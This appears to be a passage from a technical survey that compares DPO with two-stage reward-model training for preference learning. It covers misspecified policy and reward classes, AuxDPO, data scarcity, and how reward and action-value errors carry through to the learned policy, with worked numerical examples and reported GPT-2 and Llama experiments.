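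With β = 0.1, an unrestricted policy splits its choices between A and B and reaches a KL-regularised objective of 0.96. A two-stage learner given the true reward but limited to the restricted policy class picks A (or B) almost every time and reaches 0.89. DPO with the restricted class reaches only 0.67, because the labels are symmetric between A and B, which makes x = 0, the reference policy, the best fit. Shi, Song and colleagues prove that this gap can persist even when DPO collects new labels with a sampling scheme designed to align its loss with the true objective.

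Moving the restriction to the reward class reverses the result. If rewards must be linear in the same features but policies are unrestricted, the best-fitting reward is the same for all three responses. Two-stage training then stays at the reference policy and 0.67, while DPO reaches 0.96. The general results for unlimited data are:

| | Reward class contains the truth | Reward class omits the truth |
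|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the best policy | Both methods find it | DPO does at least as well |
| Policy class omits the best policy | Two-stage training does at least as well | Either can win; they tie if the classes correspond |

When the two classes correspond exactly and neither contains the truth, online DPO can beat both methods because it trains on comparisons between the current policy's own responses.

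DPO can also leave a model worse than it started. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that with unlimited data, DPO picks the policy whose implied preference probabilities are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair of responses by how often it appears in the data. If no policy in the class fits all the pairs, the frequent pairs have the most influence on which policy DPO picks.

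The example uses the same restricted policy class, with rewards of 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. Suppose β is 1 and nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. A wins 73% of them, so DPO fits x = 1. The resulting policy picks A 67% of the time, C 24% and B, the best response, only 9%. Its average reward is 0.85, compared with 1 for the uniform reference policy. If most comparisons were between A and B, DPO would move x in the right direction. A two-stage learner that knows the true rewards would choose x close to −1 and average about 1.4.

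The reference policy covers all three responses equally, so poor coverage does not cause this failure. Two-stage training with an accurate reward model cannot fail in this way. The reference policy is in the class and incurs no penalty, so any policy the second stage selects over it must earn at least as much reward.

But reward models can fail in the same way. A reward class that allows only the values x, −x and 0 would fit the same labels with x = 1 and rank A above B. With single-step responses, Q* is the reward, so an action-value class of this form would fail too. The two-stage learner does better in the example because its reward class is richer than the set of rewards that the policy class can imply.

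AuxDPO, the remedy of Gopalan and colleagues, adds an adjustable number to the implied reward of each response in the data. A penalty discourages adjustments that would change how two-stage training moves the policy from its starting point. In the example, A and B must share one adjustment, while C has its own. The fit can then match all three rewards and gives x = −1/(2β). At β = 1, x is −0.5, so the policy moves in the right direction but only about half as far as the two-stage policy. The theorem covers large β, where both policies stay near the reference and the difference between them disappears.

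The base Llama 3.1 8B model answered 25.4% of the multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro correctly. Training on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, raised this to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Training on MMLU-Pro's own training questions raised it to 46.6% and 52.0%, respectively. The paper says that AuxDPO beat the alternatives on all three models tested, but IPO, another method, gained more in one comparison on a model with 1 billion parameters. The main comparison also includes no two-stage method, although the theory is about matching two-stage training. AuxDPO may also help by absorbing noise in the labels, since every training response has its own free number.

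Nika and colleagues are more favourable to DPO when the true reward is missing from the reward class. If the best candidate in the class is within ε_app of the true reward everywhere, their bound for two-stage training has an extra 2ε_app that does not shrink with more data. For DPO, the extra term is at most of order β·KL(π_θ* ‖ π*), where π* is the optimal regularised policy and π_θ* is its best approximation in the policy class. They suggest decreasing β as the data grow so that this term vanishes.

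That works only if the divergence stays bounded, which they assume. But π* becomes more extreme as β falls. Suppose one response earns 1, another earns 0, and the class contains only the uniform policy. The divergence is then about 1/(2β), so β times the divergence approaches 1/2 as β falls. In general, this product is exactly the amount by which π_θ* falls short of π* in the KL-regularised objective, so lowering β cannot remove the shortfall caused by a policy class that is too small.

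Shi, Song and colleagues tested their predictions on the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 Large, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy class by freezing the first half of the network's blocks, and the reward class by training only the last block and the output layer. Two-stage training did better than online DPO with the weak policy and the true reward. Online DPO did better with the weak reward model, whether the policy was strong or weak. The two-stage learner was given the true reward in the strong-reward condition, so that comparison tests planning, not reward learning. The paper also uses the quality of the reward model to reconcile earlier studies, in which PPO beat DPO with a good reward model and lost to it with a weak one.

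### When both classes contain the truth but data are scarce

The true function can be hard to find even when the class contains it. In another example by Shi, Song and colleagues, a response has two tokens, each with d features, and the reward for the first token depends on only k of them. A reward model can therefore be fitted by searching for a function that uses few features. This approach doesn't work for a policy, because the log ratio of the first token also includes the soft value of what may follow, which can depend on all d features.

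After n comparisons, a reward learner that searches over all sets of k out of d features has a squared error in reward differences of order k·log d/n. DPO's error is at least of order d/n once n exceeds roughly d². With 1,000 features, of which 10 matter, and a million comparisons, the reward learner's error is about 0.00007 and DPO's is at least about 0.001, ignoring constants.

But searching all sets of 10 features is impractical. A faster method, which penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients, has a guarantee of order √(k·log d/n), or about 0.008. That is worse than DPO's 0.001, so in this range the theory proves an advantage only for the impractical search. The example also treats the second token's coefficients as known.

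In the matching experiment, Shi, Song and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, both as a reward model and with DPO. The reward model predicted preferences better than the DPO model, especially with less data. They used ordinary training instead of a sparse estimator, so the result is consistent with the theory but doesn't test its mechanism.

### How errors reach the policy

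Suppose a fitted reward function is wrong by at most ε at every step. Its estimate of any policy's return over H steps is then off by at most Hε. Planning with this reward function may overestimate the chosen policy's return by Hε and underestimate the best policy's return by the same amount, so the chosen policy's true return is at most 2Hε below the best. With 10 steps and ε = 0.05, the gap is at most 1.

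If a fitted action-value function is within ε of Q* everywhere, the greedy policy can pick an action that is worse than the best by up to 2ε. The policy's total shortfall is the sum of these gaps over H steps, so the limit is again 2Hε. Neither limit can be improved in general. If the right action earns 0.1 more than the wrong one at each of 10 steps, errors of 0.05 in opposite directions make the two look equal, and the learner may choose wrongly every time.

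The same ε is harder to achieve for action-values because they cover a larger range. Suppose a class can represent any function to within 1% of its range, and an episode has 50 steps with rewards between 0 and 1. The reward errors are at most 0.01, and the loss is at most 1 out of a possible 50. An action-value can be as large as the number of steps left, so its error can reach 0.5 at the first step, and the bound on the loss grows to about 26. A longer horizon increases both the number of decisions and the size of the action-values. An advantage class avoids the increase in size if no single action is worse than the best by more than 1.

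Large errors in Q can be harmless, though, because they matter only if they change the order of the actions. A candidate f is optimal for the rewards it implies, so a Bellman error of at most ε at each step limits the loss to 2Hε, even if f is wrong by Hε at the first step.

With a KL penalty, small errors do less harm, but reward errors can add up before they affect a decision. Suppose the first token of a 100-token response decides whether its style is formal or casual. The two styles are equally good, the reference policy chooses each half the time, and β is 0.1. A reward model that overrates every formal token by 0.001 and underrates every casual one by 0.001 will overrate the formal return by 0.1 and underrate the casual return by 0.1. The optimal policy for this reward writes formally 88% of the time and loses 0.033 in the KL-regularised objective. Suppose instead that an action-value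 function makes errors of 0.001 in opposite directions on two equally good tokens at each of the 100 steps. The total loss is about 0.0005. An action-value function fitted directly does not add up 100 reward errors, but it has to represent the sum of 100 rewards as accurately as the reward model represents each one.

Comparisons of whole trajectories control errors in the differences between returns, rather than errors at each step. If the learned differences are off by at most ε for every pair, an unrestricted planner loses at most ε in return, with no factor of the horizon H. Longer episodes still increase the link constant κ and make whole trajectories harder to cover.

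A restricted policy class adds its own loss. In two-stage training, the final policy falls short of the best unrestricted one by at most the shortfall of the best policy in the class plus the largest error in the learned return differences. DPO has no comparable bound, because it never evaluates the policies in its class under a separately learned reward. In the example with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, the best policy in the class has a KL-regularised objective of about 1.15, while DPO, with unlimited labels, mostly for comparisons of A with C, ends at 0.58.
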